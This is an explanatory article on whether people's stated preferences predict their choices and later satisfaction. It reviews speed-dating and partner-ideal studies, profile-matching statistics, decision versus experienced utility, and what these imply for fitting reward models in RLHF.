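# Do people's stated preferences predict what will satisfy them, and what does that mean for training AI on human preferences?

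## What is to be predicted: statements, choices and satisfaction

A stated preference is what a person says they want, or how important they say an attribute is, apart from any particular choice. Psychologists collect such statements about romantic partners, and market researchers collect them about products. AI developers collect related data, people's judgements of AI responses, to train their systems. All of them rely on a link between what people say or pick at one moment and what they will be glad of later. Researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning study that link, using different words for much the same ideas.

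A woman might use a nine-point scale to rate how much she wants each of several traits in a partner, giving ambition a 9 and a sense of humour a 5. Over the next few months she meets a dozen men and chooses one who is very funny but has little ambition. A year later a researcher asks how satisfied she is with the relationship, and she answers 6 out of 7.

Her ratings are her stated preferences. Her revealed preferences are the weights that the traits carried in her responses to the dozen men, and a researcher has to infer them. If she liked the more ambitious men better, other things being equal, ambition had a positive weight. We can infer little about these weights from her final choice alone, because the man she picked differs from the others in many ways and she may have picked him despite his lack of ambition. Her answer a year later is her realised satisfaction, which means how good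 a person finds an outcome after living with it.

Arguments about whether people "know what they want" tend to slide between three different comparisons.

| Comparison | Question | Data a study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Statement against choice | Do people who say they want a trait favour options that have it? | Stated preferences, and responses to several options |
| Statement against later satisfaction | Are people happier with outcomes that fit what they said they wanted? | Stated preferences, the traits of the outcome, and a rating after living with it |
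| Choice against later satisfaction | Do the options that win people's choices also make them happy? | Choices, and a later rating |

Most studies test only one of these. A dating-app study has data on thousands of swipes but none on relationships. A survey of couples measures satisfaction but doesn't record whom the respondents turned down.

A result for one comparison does not carry over to the others. A man might say he wants a tall partner, choose a tall partner, and find that height makes no difference to how happy he is. Another might say that kindness matters most, choose on looks, and be miserable a year later because his partner is unkind. His statement didn't match his choice, but it would have been a rather good guide to his satisfaction. The same is true of correlations, which measure on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities move together. If statements correlate at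 0.5 with choices, and choices at 0.5 with satisfaction, the correlation between statements and satisfaction can still lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

How well stated preferences predict choices depends on what people know when they choose. In *Summarized Attribute Preferences Have Unique Antecedents and Consequences*, da Silva Frost, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked 555 people how much they wanted intelligence and confidence in a partner. The same people rated their desire for the people in 100 dating-profile photographs, which other raters had scored for how intelligent and confident the faces looked. Each participant's revealed preference for a trait was the slope of their desire ratings on that trait's scores. Revealed and stated preferences correlated at only 0.18 for intelligence and 0.08 for confidence. Participants then considered new dating websites. When they had only a description,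 such as a site for people seeking smart partners, their stated preferences predicted their interest at about 0.3 and their revealed preferences at about 0.1. When they had seen sample photographs from two sites and had to pick one, revealed preferences predicted their choice better (0.28 and 0.37) than stated preferences did (0.12 and 0.15). Participants never met potential partners, so the study doesn't show how well either kind of preference predicts satisfaction.

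Researchers sometimes report a correlation between people's ideals and the traits of their current partners, but this does not show that ideals predict choices or satisfaction. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson argue in *Best Practices for Testing the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching* that such a correlation includes neither a choice nor a rating of the outcome, and that it can arise when ideals play no part in selection. For example, educated people mostly meet other educated people and come to say that they value education, but within their circle they may be no more likely to date the more educated. The correlation can also arise because people revise their ideals to fit the partner they have.

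A long-running German study comes close to the opening case. *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits* (Driebe et al., 2023) reports on 178 people who stated their ideals for a partner in 2006 and were asked in 2019 about the 322 relationships they had had since. Their old ideals correlated with how they saw those later partners, but their current ideals correlated more strongly, which fits the suspicion that people adjust their wishes to their partners. The study also found more commitment in relationships where the partner came closer to the ideals. This finding tests stated preferences against something like satisfaction, although it too relies on participants' own perceptions of their partners' traits.

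### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists make a similar distinction between two meanings of "utility". *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. Bentham and nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean experienced utility. Later economists dropped that meaning for two reasons. They argued that feelings can't be measured, and that measuring them is unnecessary because rational people who want pleasure will choose what pleases them, so their choices already show what does.

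The paper's counterexample is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the left gives him an electric shock every time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he does not care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though the left one has lower experienced utility.

People with intact memories make a milder version of the same mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial repeated those 60 seconds and added 30 more, during which the water warmed by one degree and was still unpleasant, though less so for most of them. When participants chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short one and more.

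The proposed explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and give its duration almost no weight. The warmer finish improved their memory of the long trial, and they chose based on that memory. When the researchers instead described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always preferred the short one. A judgement made from a description therefore served people better than a choice informed by experience, which is a reason to doubt the view that behaviour is the truth and statements are noise. *Back to Bentham?* concludes that the claim that decisions maximise utility is "not a tautology; it can be proved false".

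"Realised satisfaction" could mean either of two things that Kahneman and colleagues distinguish in the same framework: instant utility, which people report moment by moment, and remembered utility, their later judgement of the whole episode. The 6 out of 7 in the opening case is remembered utility. It may differ from the sum of the year's good and bad days, and a pleasant final month could raise it. It is unclear how far the cold-water pattern extends to something as long and mixed as a relationship, since the experiments used short episodes in which people were passive. The framework also includes predicted utility, a belief about how an outcome will feel. A partner wish-list is probably best read as predicted utility when someone offers it as a guide to their own happiness.

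This does not make pleasure the only standard for judging choices. The paper limits its analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already identified experienced utility as relevant. Someone may stay in a hard job or with a demanding partner for reasons that no satisfaction scale measures, and in that case a gap between choice and satisfaction is not a mistake.

### What almost everyone wants, and what one person wants

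Suppose the woman had also given kindness a 9, the man turned out to be kind, and she was happy. Her list seems to have predicted her happiness, but a stranger's list would have too, because nearly everyone rates kindness highly and is happier with a kind partner.

Eastwick and Joel (2025), in *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, call what people like on average "normative desirability" and distinguish it from what some people like more than others do. If a person's list of desired traits contains information specific to that person, its ratings should work as weights, so a partner's intelligence should add more to the happiness of people who rated intelligence as important than to the happiness of people who did not. A score that adds up how well a partner fits the list mixes this individual part with the shared part. They report that in a study of more than 10,000 people in 43 countries,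 scores that left normative desirability in gave effects at least twice as large as they should have been.

The shared part is still useful to a company that sells one product to everybody, since it mostly needs to know what everybody likes. A matchmaker, or an AI assistant meant to adapt to its user, needs the individual part. Evidence that preferences predict satisfaction can be sound and still reflect only the shared part.

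### From choices to numbers

To get revealed preferences out of a set of choices, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one gives each option a utility *u* and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both utilities doesn't change it. This also means that no point on the scale stands for "good enough", and a person may pick A over B with near certainty while disliking both.

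Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and economists call it a logit choice model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the model by supposing that each option has an underlying value, that random noise changes this value at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the higher resulting value. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the formula above.

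A conjoint experiment randomly varies several attributes of an option at once. The analyst typically writes *u* as a weighted sum of the attributes, and the fitted weights are the revealed preferences. If ambition has a weight of 1, people will choose the more ambitious of two otherwise identical profiles about 73% of the time.

AI developers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. This network, called a reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which serves as *u*. It is trained on preference labels, each recording which of two responses a person preferred. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the recorded preferences. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.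 This method is maximum-likelihood estimation, which looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Standard alignment pipelines fit their reward models this way, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two assumptions of the model that real preferences violate. One is that only differences in reward matter. The other is that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. A rater who compares one pair of answers on accuracy, the next on tone and the last on length can easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

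Another weakness is that combining many people's labels can hide disagreement between them. If A is chosen 73% of the time, the labels may come from one person who wavers, or from a hundred people of whom 73 firmly want A and 27 just as firmly want B. If half of a population prefers blunt answers by a utility difference of 3 and the other half prefers gentle ones by the same amount, the choices average 50% and the fitted difference is zero. A model with no information about the individual would then represent two strong tastes as indifference.

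### Why the comparisons matter for training AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers collect preference labels, fit a reward model to them, and then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the system's previous behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains these steps at book length. RLHF is now one of several components of the later stages of training. Where a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly. They use preferences where no such check exists, such as for judging tone, clarity or which of two poems is better.

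In Kahneman's terms, a reward model estimates decision utility, which is inferred from what raters chose under the conditions in which they chose it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these labels are not ground truth, because people give them under instructions and time pressure and often face ambiguous cases. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, adds that preferences shift with framing and drift even during labelling. Fitting the labels more closely solves neither problem. Even a reward model that reproduced every label would only predict choices. An ordinary preference dataset doesn't record whether people are later glad of the responses they chose, so it can't show how well choice matches satisfaction.

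A user might say that she wants frank advice about a business plan, pick the more encouraging of two replies, and regret six months later that she acted on it. Training on her instruction, her choice and her regret would each produce a different assistant. Choices are the cheapest of these to collect, but they can fail as a training signal when, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions, a rater rewards a confident answer that is wrong.

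## How to test whether stated preferences predict anything

Preference matching is the hypothesis that people evaluate a partner or product more highly when it fits their stated ideals. To test it, researchers need a person's ideals, the traits of a particular partner, an outcome such as attraction or satisfaction, and a measure of how well the traits fit the ideals. Their choice of measure has a large effect on what they conclude. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 earlier studies of people evaluating someone they had met face to face. Few reported more than one measure of fit, and researchers who relied on the weaker measures were more likely to conclude that ideals matter.

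### Ideal-trait correlations

The weakest measure takes one trait at a time. Researchers ask many people how ambitious they want a partner to be and how ambitious their partner is, and then fit

Partner's trait = β0 + β1 × Ideal + error.

If both ratings are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, β1 is their correlation. It should be positive if people pick partners who fit their ideals.

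The equation contains no outcome, and ideals can line up with traits for reasons other than the shared social circles and revised ideals described in the previous section. Attractive people tend to end up with attractive partners, and they may also value looks because they are attractive themselves. People who badly want an intelligent partner may talk themselves into thinking they have one. Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy Between Stated and Revealed Mate Preferences*, mention a further possibility: badly matched couples may break up before any researcher can recruit them. Ideals would then affect whether couples stay together without affecting how they form, and researchers couldn't tell these two effects apart from the correlation.

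### The raw pattern metric

The raw pattern metric is the correlation, across many traits, between one person's ratings of their ideals and their ratings of their partner. For example, Ana might rate her ideals on a nine-point scale and then rate her partner Ben on the same traits.

| | Kind | Attractive | Ambitious | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ideals | 9 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Sample's average ideals | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
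| Ben's traits | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sample's average partner | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Writing I for the ideals, T for the traits, and Ī and T̄ for Ana's own averages across the four traits, the formula is

r = Σ(I − Ī)(T − T̄) / √[Σ(I − Ī)² × Σ(T − T̄)²].

Ana's ideals average 6.75 and Ben's traits average 6.25. The top of the fraction comes to 17.25 and the bottom to 21.73, so r is about 0.79, which looks like an excellent match. Researchers usually convert r to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] and spreads out the values near 1 and −1. They then test whether z predicts the outcome across many couples:

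Evaluation = β0 + β1 × z + error.

The matching hypothesis predicts a positive β1. But Ana's correlation of 0.79 with Ben depends little on what is distinctive about her ideals. About 70% of its numerator comes from religiousness, where Ana's ideal, Ben's trait and both sample averages are all 3. Ben matches the sample's average ideals more closely than Ana's, with a correlation of 0.98.

A partner with generally desirable traits, like the kind man in the previous section, fits almost anybody's list, so the match score will predict happiness even if nobody's individual ideals make any difference. This is the normative-desirability confound. It also makes it hard to tell good matches from bad ones, since nearly every score is high. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* when they compared partners'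 ratings of their emotions. Correlations on the raw ratings were high for all couples at all moments.

### Euclidean distance

A correlation compares only the shapes of two lists. If Ana met Dan, whom she rates 7, 5, 6 and 1, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although Dan falls two points short of her ideals on every trait. Euclidean distance takes such shortfalls into account:

d = √Σ(I − T)².

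For Ana and Ben, the differences are 0, −1, 3 and 0, so the distance is d = √10, or about 3.2. For Ana and Dan, d = 4. A smaller distance means a closer fit, so Ben is the better match by this measure. The hypothesis predicts that evaluations fall as distance grows.

Distance has the same confound as the raw pattern metric. Most people's ideals for desirable traits sit near the top of the scale, so a partner with better traits is closer to nearly everyone's ideals. The sample's average ideals are only 1 point from Ben. If everyone wanted a 9 on every trait, the distance would depend only on the partner's traits. Eastwick and colleagues therefore grade both measures as weak evidence in their study's supplemental material.

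Subtracting the sample averages helps with correlations but is unsuitable for distances. Zhao and colleagues point out that it shifts the two scales by different amounts, so a distance of zero would no longer mean that the partner has what the person asked for.

### The corrected pattern metric

The corrected pattern metric is the same correlation, calculated after subtracting each item's sample average. Ana's ideals become 0, −1, +2 and 0, because she cares less than the average person about looks and more about ambition. Ben's traits become +1, +1, −1 and 0, because he is kinder and better looking than the average partner, and less ambitious.

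The correlation between these two lists is about −0.90. Where Ana's wishes differ from other people's, Ben differs in the opposite direction. Her raw score of +0.79 mostly reflected what everyone wants, and it hid a poor individual match.

Suppose another woman, Carla, has ideals of 9, 9, 4 and 3. She wants looks more than most people do and ambition less, so Ben suits her. Her corrected correlation with him is +0.90. Her raw correlation is 0.97, not far above Ana's 0.79, even though the two women's individual tastes are exact opposites.

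If the corrected metric predicts evaluations across a large sample, that is much better evidence for matching than a raw correlation. But like any correlation, the metric doesn't measure overall level, so Dan would score no worse if Ana rated him a point lower on every trait. It also needs many traits to be reliable. Four are enough only for an illustration, and with two, a correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined.

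Subtracting averages may also fail to remove all of the shared part. Suppose most people's ideals lean slightly towards the conventional pattern, while a few people's depart far from it. The average will lie between the two groups, and a generally desirable partner will still get a positive score from the majority. One remedy is to add a second predictor for how well the partner fits what people in general want. When Eastwick and colleagues did this, the effect of the corrected metric fell by almost half.

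*Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* takes a related approach to similarity between partners' personalities. It keeps the averages in and uses both the positivity of the profiles and the distance between them as predictors.

### The level metric

The level metric returns to one trait at a time, but this time with an outcome:

Evaluation = β0 + β1 × Ideal + β2 × Trait + β3 × (Ideal × Trait) + error.

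β2 measures how much the trait adds for a person with average ideals, so it captures the trait's general appeal. β1 accounts for any tendency of people with high ideals to be more or less satisfied whatever their partner is like. The test is β3, which measures whether the trait adds more for people who say they want it more. For each person, an extra unit of the trait changes the evaluation by β2 + β3 × Ideal.

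Suppose all variables are standardised, β2 is 0.30 and β3 is 0.10. If a partner's ambition is one standard deviation higher, a person with an average ideal for ambition rates that partner 0.30 standard deviations higher. The increase is 0.40 for a person whose ideal is one standard deviation above average and 0.20 for a person whose ideal is one standard deviation below. If β3 were zero, the increase would be the same for all three, and their stated ideals for ambition would not help us predict what suits each of them.

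When each person evaluates many partners, researchers can instead calculate how much each person's evaluations rise with a trait, then correlate that slope with how much the person says they want the trait. Da Silva Frost and colleagues did this with photographs.

β3 can also be positive because the relationship between a partner's trait and satisfaction is curved. Suppose satisfaction rises faster near the top of the ambition scale for everyone, whatever their ideals. People with high ideals tend to report more ambitious partners, so more of them are on the steep part of the curve, and the product term picks up some of the curvature. Response surface analysis addresses this by adding the squares of the ideal and the trait to the regression. *Testing Similarity Effects with Dyadic Response Surface Analysis* (Schönbrodt, Humberg and Nestler, 2018) presents a version for data from both members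 of a couple, as an alternative to difference scores and profile-similarity indices.

The main practical problem with the level metric is that the effects it measures are small. If ten unrelated traits matter equally to attraction, each can explain only about a tenth of the variation, and individual differences in the weight of one trait explain only part of that. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues where people judged partners entirely by their stated preferences, β3 was 0.21 with two traits and 0.023 with 25. So a person's stated preferences can guide them well as a whole even when the coefficient for one trait is tiny.

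Detecting small effects requires large samples. Eastwick and colleagues calculated that a study would need 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a β3 of 0.04, the average in their data. The largest of the 35 earlier studies had 793. A null result from a few hundred participants is therefore weak evidence about whether an effect of that size exists.

### How important, or how much?

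Researchers have asked people about their ideal partner in two ways. In an importance question, people rate how much a trait matters, from "not at all" to "extremely important". In a level question, they rate how much of the trait their ideal partner would have, from "well below average" to "well above average". Zhao and colleagues found that answers to the two questions correlate at 0.55 to 0.71 for the same trait, so they overlap but are not interchangeable.

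An importance rating works as a weight. It suits the level metric (which, despite its name, does not call for level questions), because a person who gives a trait more importance should respond more steeply to it. It also suits a weighted sum over many traits. Zhao and colleagues call their version "trait appeal":

Trait appeal = average over traits of [Importance × (Trait − midpoint of the scale)].

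If the midpoint isn't subtracted, the formula implies that people who care most about humour are the most drawn to a humourless partner. For a partner who scores 2 out of 7 on humour, someone who rates its importance at 7 would add 14 points, and someone who rates it at 3 would add only 6. Subtracting the midpoint of 4 changes these scores to −14 and −6. Trait appeal is still subject to the normative-desirability confound, because better traits raise the score whatever the weights are.

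A level rating sets a target that a partner can exceed or fall short of, so it suits a distance measure, either across many traits or for one trait as the absolute difference |Ideal − Trait|. Level questions are also the only sensible choice for traits that some people want a lot of and others want very little of. Someone who loves quiet people can't easily say how important extraversion is. If they answer "extremely", meaning that they want very little of it, the analyst will group them with people who love extraverts. The two groups' opposite slopes cancel out, and β3 can be zero even though everyone in the study is choosing by their ideals.

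Combining level questions with the level metric can also produce a false null in another way. Suppose one man wants a partner whose ambition is 7, another wants a 9, and both judge partners only by their distance from that target. If all the partners they meet score between 3 and 6, each extra point of ambition brings a partner one point closer to both targets. The two men therefore have the same slope and β3 is zero, even though their targets fully determine their evaluations. The mismatch does less harm when partners fall on both sides of people's targets, because people who want more of a trait then tend to have steeper slopes.

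Measuring the distance between importance ratings and a partner's traits is also a mistake. A woman who rates the importance of religion as 1 may not mind whether her partner is religious, but the formula treats a devout partner as a poor match.

When Zhao and colleagues deliberately mismatched questions and measures, the effects were generally smaller. But they identify only a few published studies with this mismatch, so it can't explain most of the null results in the field.

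### Swapped ideals and shuffled traits

Researchers can test whether a match score depends on the individual by recalculating it with someone else's ideals. They score each participant's partner against a stranger's ideals and test how well that score predicts the participant's evaluation of the partner. If the stranger's ideals predict the evaluation as well as the participant's own, the match score contains no useful information about what that participant in particular wants.

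Jehan Sparks and colleagues used this control in a study of blind dates, which Zhao and colleagues describe. Each participant rated their date on the traits they valued most and on the traits that another participant of the same sex valued most. The first set of ratings predicted attraction no better than the second.

*A comparison of mean partialing and dual-hypothesis testing to evaluate stereotype effects* distinguishes the null hypothesis that the similarity between two profiles is zero from the null hypothesis that it is no greater than chance would produce. Ana's raw correlation of 0.79 is far from zero, but Carla's list and the average list both fit Ben better than Ana's does. Chance is the right benchmark for most questions about matching.

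A permutation test repeats such a comparison thousands of times. Researchers calculate the statistic on the real data, shuffle the ideals at random, and recalculate it after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one. If 3,000 of 10,000 shuffles do as well, p is 0.3, and the real pairing is not clearly better than a random one.

It matters what researchers shuffle. Zhao and colleagues shuffled traits, each time applying the same new order to all participants, so that everyone's ideal for creativity might be compared with their partner's confidence. Euclidean distance and trait appeal predicted attraction in all 50,000 shuffles, so both measures can reach statistical significance even when ideals are paired with the wrong traits.

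But a raw score could beat the trait-shuffled versions just because everyone likes kind partners. After the shuffle, most people's high ideal for kindness is no longer compared with their partner's kindness, so the shuffle removes the effect of shared preferences along with that of individual ones. Shuffling ideals between people removes only the individual effect, so it is the better control for testing whether a particular person's answers are worth collecting.

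### How a weak predictor comes to look strong

Leaving the shared part in is probably the most common mistake, and a large drop from the raw to the corrected correlation is a sign of it. A related mistake is to test a score that combines ideals and traits without accounting for the ideals and traits themselves. If ideals barely vary between people and traits vary a lot, the difference between ideals and traits mostly measures the traits. A researcher can check for this by entering all the ideals and traits as separate predictors alongside the score. In the speed-dating data of Zhao and colleagues, none of the combined scores improved the prediction after this step, including the corrected pattern metric, which had passed the trait shuffle.

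Some researchers skip the calculation and ask people directly how well their partner matches their ideals. The answers predict satisfaction well, but a happy person tends to say their partner is just what they wanted. The warning sign is that these answers correlate very highly with plain ratings of how good the partner's traits are.

Contentment with a partner can also bias ratings of ordinary traits. In 30 of the 35 earlier studies that Eastwick and colleagues reviewed, participants rated their own partners' traits. If contentment biases those ratings, the effect should shrink when researchers use a measure that is harder to reinterpret, so Eastwick and colleagues used the partner's level of education. They also followed a separate group who had stated their ideals while still single, to check whether people had adjusted their ideals to fit their partners.

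Testing many traits also produces false positives. If a study tests 35 independent traits and none has a real effect, there is an 83% chance that at least one result will fall below the usual 5% threshold. These false positives typically appear as a few isolated findings that change from one sample to the next. Eastwick and colleagues guarded against this with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of 35 p-values to be below 0.05/35, or about 0.0014, the next smallest below 0.05/34, and so on.

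Significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the true effect. With 150 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.04, any significant positive result will be at least four times the true value, and studies that miss the threshold may never be published. In a literature with this problem, the smallest studies report the largest effects, and the effects shrink in larger replications.

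## What happens when people meet: speed-dating and blind dates

At a speed-dating event, people go on a series of dates lasting a few minutes each and then say whom they would like to see again. Researchers can ask them about their ideals beforehand and, because each person evaluates many partners, estimate how much a trait affects that person's attraction. The daters have only just met, so they have had little reason to revise their ideals to fit a particular partner. These studies measure attraction at a first meeting, which is close to choice, but they don't measure later satisfaction.

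### The Northwestern speed-dates

For *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2007) ran seven of these events for 163 students at Northwestern University, 81 of them women. Between 6 and 13 days beforehand, the students rated from 1 to 9 how important various characteristics were in an ideal partner. The researchers combined the answers into three traits: physical attractiveness, earning prospects (which included ambition) and being personable (fun, responsive, trustworthy and friendly). The students also rated how much each characteristic would matter when they decided whether to say yes to someone after a four-minute date.

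At the event, each student had 9 to 13 four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex. After each date they had two minutes to rate the partner's characteristics, the chemistry they felt and their romantic desire. The desire score averaged three answers: how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes. Later they gave each date a yes or no on a website, and pairs who both said yes could message each other. For the next month the students received a questionnaire every three days about these matches and anyone else who interested them romantically. The last questionnaire asked about their ideals again.

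Eastwick and Finkel calculated how steeply each student's desire, chemistry and chance of saying yes rose with each trait across the student's dates. They then correlated these slopes with the students' stated preferences. If students knew what attracted them, those who said looks were very important should have had steeper slopes for looks.

People's stated preferences did not predict whom they desired. The correlation between how important people said a trait was in an ideal partner and how much it affected their desire was 0.03 for attractiveness, 0.14 for earning prospects and −0.04 for being personable. Asking how important each trait would be in their decision after a speed-date worked no better (0.02, 0.10 and −0.13). The researchers calculated 72 such correlations, using several versions of both measures. Two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative, while chance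 alone would produce three or four significant results.

Careless answers can't easily explain this, because the stated preferences were fairly stable. Students' ratings of the importance of attractiveness correlated at 0.68 with their ratings a month later. The slopes were also partly consistent. Students whose desire rose steeply with looks also tended to feel more chemistry with good-looking dates (a correlation of 0.62), although the correlation with their decisions to say yes was weaker (0.24).

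Students liked dates more the better they rated them on a trait, even when the date surpassed them on it. This makes it less likely that they held back from people who matched their ideals because they expected rejection. The results also didn't depend on how much students wanted a serious relationship, and students who thought they were very desirable did not react to dates more in line with their ideals. An earlier speed-dating study by Iyengar and colleagues, which Eastwick and Finkel cite, had found correlations between 0.00 and 0.17.

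With 163 people, however, a correlation of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.18, so the study rules out a strong link for any one trait but not a weak link. It also compares each student's ideals only with reactions at the event. The month of follow-up was used to compare men with women instead.

### Men, women and the 2014 meta-analysis

Men in the study rated attractiveness as more important in an ideal partner than women did (8.0 vs. 7.2), and women rated earning prospects as more important than men did (7.7 vs. 6.9). Surveys in many countries have found the same differences. If these ratings describe what attracts people, a partner's looks should affect men's interest more than women's, and a partner's earning prospects should affect women's interest more than men's.

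Eastwick and Finkel found neither difference. They averaged measures of interest from the speed-dating event and the following month. Partners' attractiveness correlated with interest in them at 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women, and their earning prospects correlated with it at 0.19 and 0.16.

A much larger test followed in 2014. *The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences*, a meta-analysis by Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues, pooled results from many studies, all of which had people evaluate someone they had met face to face. It covered 97 samples with 29,414 people for attractiveness, and 56 samples with 50,113 people for earning prospects.

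| Correlation with romantic evaluation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's attractiveness, all samples | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Partner's attractiveness, before a relationship | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Partner's earning prospects, all samples | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Partner's earning prospects, before a relationship | 0.11 | 0.14 |

None of the differences between men and women was significant. Publication bias is less of a worry than usual because only 27 of the 95 articles had reported the relevant correlations. The team calculated the others from available data or asked the original researchers for them.

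The correlations depend heavily on who judges the trait. When people rated their own partner's looks, the correlations were 0.53 for men and 0.50 for women. With more objective measures, such as ratings by outside observers, they fell to 0.32 and 0.26. For earning prospects, they fell from 0.27 to 0.03 for men and from 0.28 to 0.05 for women. Some of the drop may occur because people rate someone they like more generously, and some because people's tastes really do differ.

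This meta-analysis uses a person's sex as a stand-in for their stated preference. This is crude because men's and women's stated preferences overlap a great deal, and plenty of women care more about looks than the average man does. The figures in the table show that the average man and the average woman respond to these two traits in much the same way, but not whether a particular person's ideals predict that person's attraction.

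### Chosen partners and longer dates

One objection to speed-dating studies is that the daters may be too alike. If nobody at an event has poor earning prospects, a person who would reject such a partner never gets the chance. In online replies to their critics, Eastwick and Finkel accept this objection for earning prospects at their student events, where about three-quarters of the daters scored above the midpoint of the scale. They reject it for attractiveness, because the daters' ratings of each other covered most of the scale.

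Li, Yong and colleagues, in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages* (2013), dealt with the problem by having participants meet people selected as low or medium on a trait. Zhao and colleagues report that stated preferences then did correspond to attraction, both for social status (142 participants) and for physical attractiveness (93 participants). This fits the idea that people use some traits mainly to rule partners out, so their preferences show only when some partners fall short.

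The weakness of the design is that it used few partners. According to Eastwick and Finkel, the attractiveness study had only eight, two for each combination of sex and level of attractiveness, and the status study had 24. If one of the two less attractive men was also rude, the analysis would attribute the effect of his rudeness to his looks. Adding participants wouldn't fix this, because they would all meet the same two men.

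Valentine and colleagues (2020) did not select the partners in their speed-dating study of 216 people, but they still found that those who said they wanted a warm and trustworthy partner responded more strongly to dates who seemed to have those qualities. Zhao and colleagues, who describe the study, think its events produced more ratings than earlier ones because each person had more dates. But they consider it, like the work of Li and colleagues, too small to detect effects of a realistic size. If they are right, the significant results in both studies probably exaggerate the true effects.

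Short dates probably don't explain the earlier null results, even though four minutes may be too little time for people to notice whether someone has the traits they want. Sparks and colleagues (2020) studied blind dates that lasted an hour, and participants' own most valued traits still predicted attraction no better than a stranger's most valued traits did. However, the study's 138 participants are too few to rule out a modest advantage for a person's own list.

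*Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) covered a longer period, with 208 single people reporting on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the corrected pattern metric predicted romantic outcomes less well than the raw one, and its effect was not statistically significant. So most of the apparent effect of matching seems to have come from qualities that nearly everyone likes.

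### A sample of 1,145 speed-daters

Zhao and colleagues collected data on many more dates at the University of Queensland between 2014 and 2019. Their 1,145 participants, mostly first-year psychology students, met in groups with two to five people of each sex. After each three-minute date, they rated their partner on nine traits and on overall attractiveness.

Using the level metric, Zhao and colleagues found that four of the nine traits mattered significantly more to people who said they were important.

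| Trait | Level-metric coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Creativity | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Intelligence | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Kindness and understanding | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Ambition | 0.026 | 0.080 |
| Attractive face | 0.017 | 0.121 |
| Attractive body | 0.005 | 0.647 |
| Funniness | 0.005 | 0.829 |
| Finding the participant funny | 0.004 | 0.872 |

All nine coefficients are positive, and an analysis of all the traits together also gave a significant coefficient of 0.011. These results are better evidence of a real link than any single row.

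The effects are tiny. If a date seems one standard deviation more confident, someone who values confidence one standard deviation more than average raises their rating of the date's attractiveness by 0.05 standard deviations more than an average person does. That is about 0.06 of a point on the study's seven-point scale.

The four significant results out of nine are also less secure than they look. Only confidence remains significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for nine tests. A second analysis, which used the distance between the level of a trait people wanted and the level they saw in their date, gave significant results for intelligence, funniness and an attractive face. Of these, only intelligence was among the first four.

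The participants stated their preferences after their dates, which is another reason for caution. Someone who had just enjoyed talking to a very confident person might therefore have rated confidence as more important, which would produce a correspondence even if preferences played no part in the attraction. Eastwick and Finkel avoided this problem by asking about preferences at least six days before the dates.

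### Why one trait can predict so little

Coefficients will be small if people judge partners on many traits at once, as the simulations by Zhao and colleagues in the previous section suggested. A simplified model shows why.

Suppose attraction is the sum of *k* independent traits, all with the same weight and a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent traits add up, so attraction has a variance of *k* and a standard deviation of √k. The covariance between one trait and the sum is 1, because the trait is related only to itself. The correlation between that trait and attraction is therefore

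r = 1 / √k.

With nine traits, each trait's correlation with attraction is 0.33, so each explains 11% of the variation in attraction. With 25 traits, the correlation is 0.20 and each explains 4%. In both cases, the traits together explain all of the variation.

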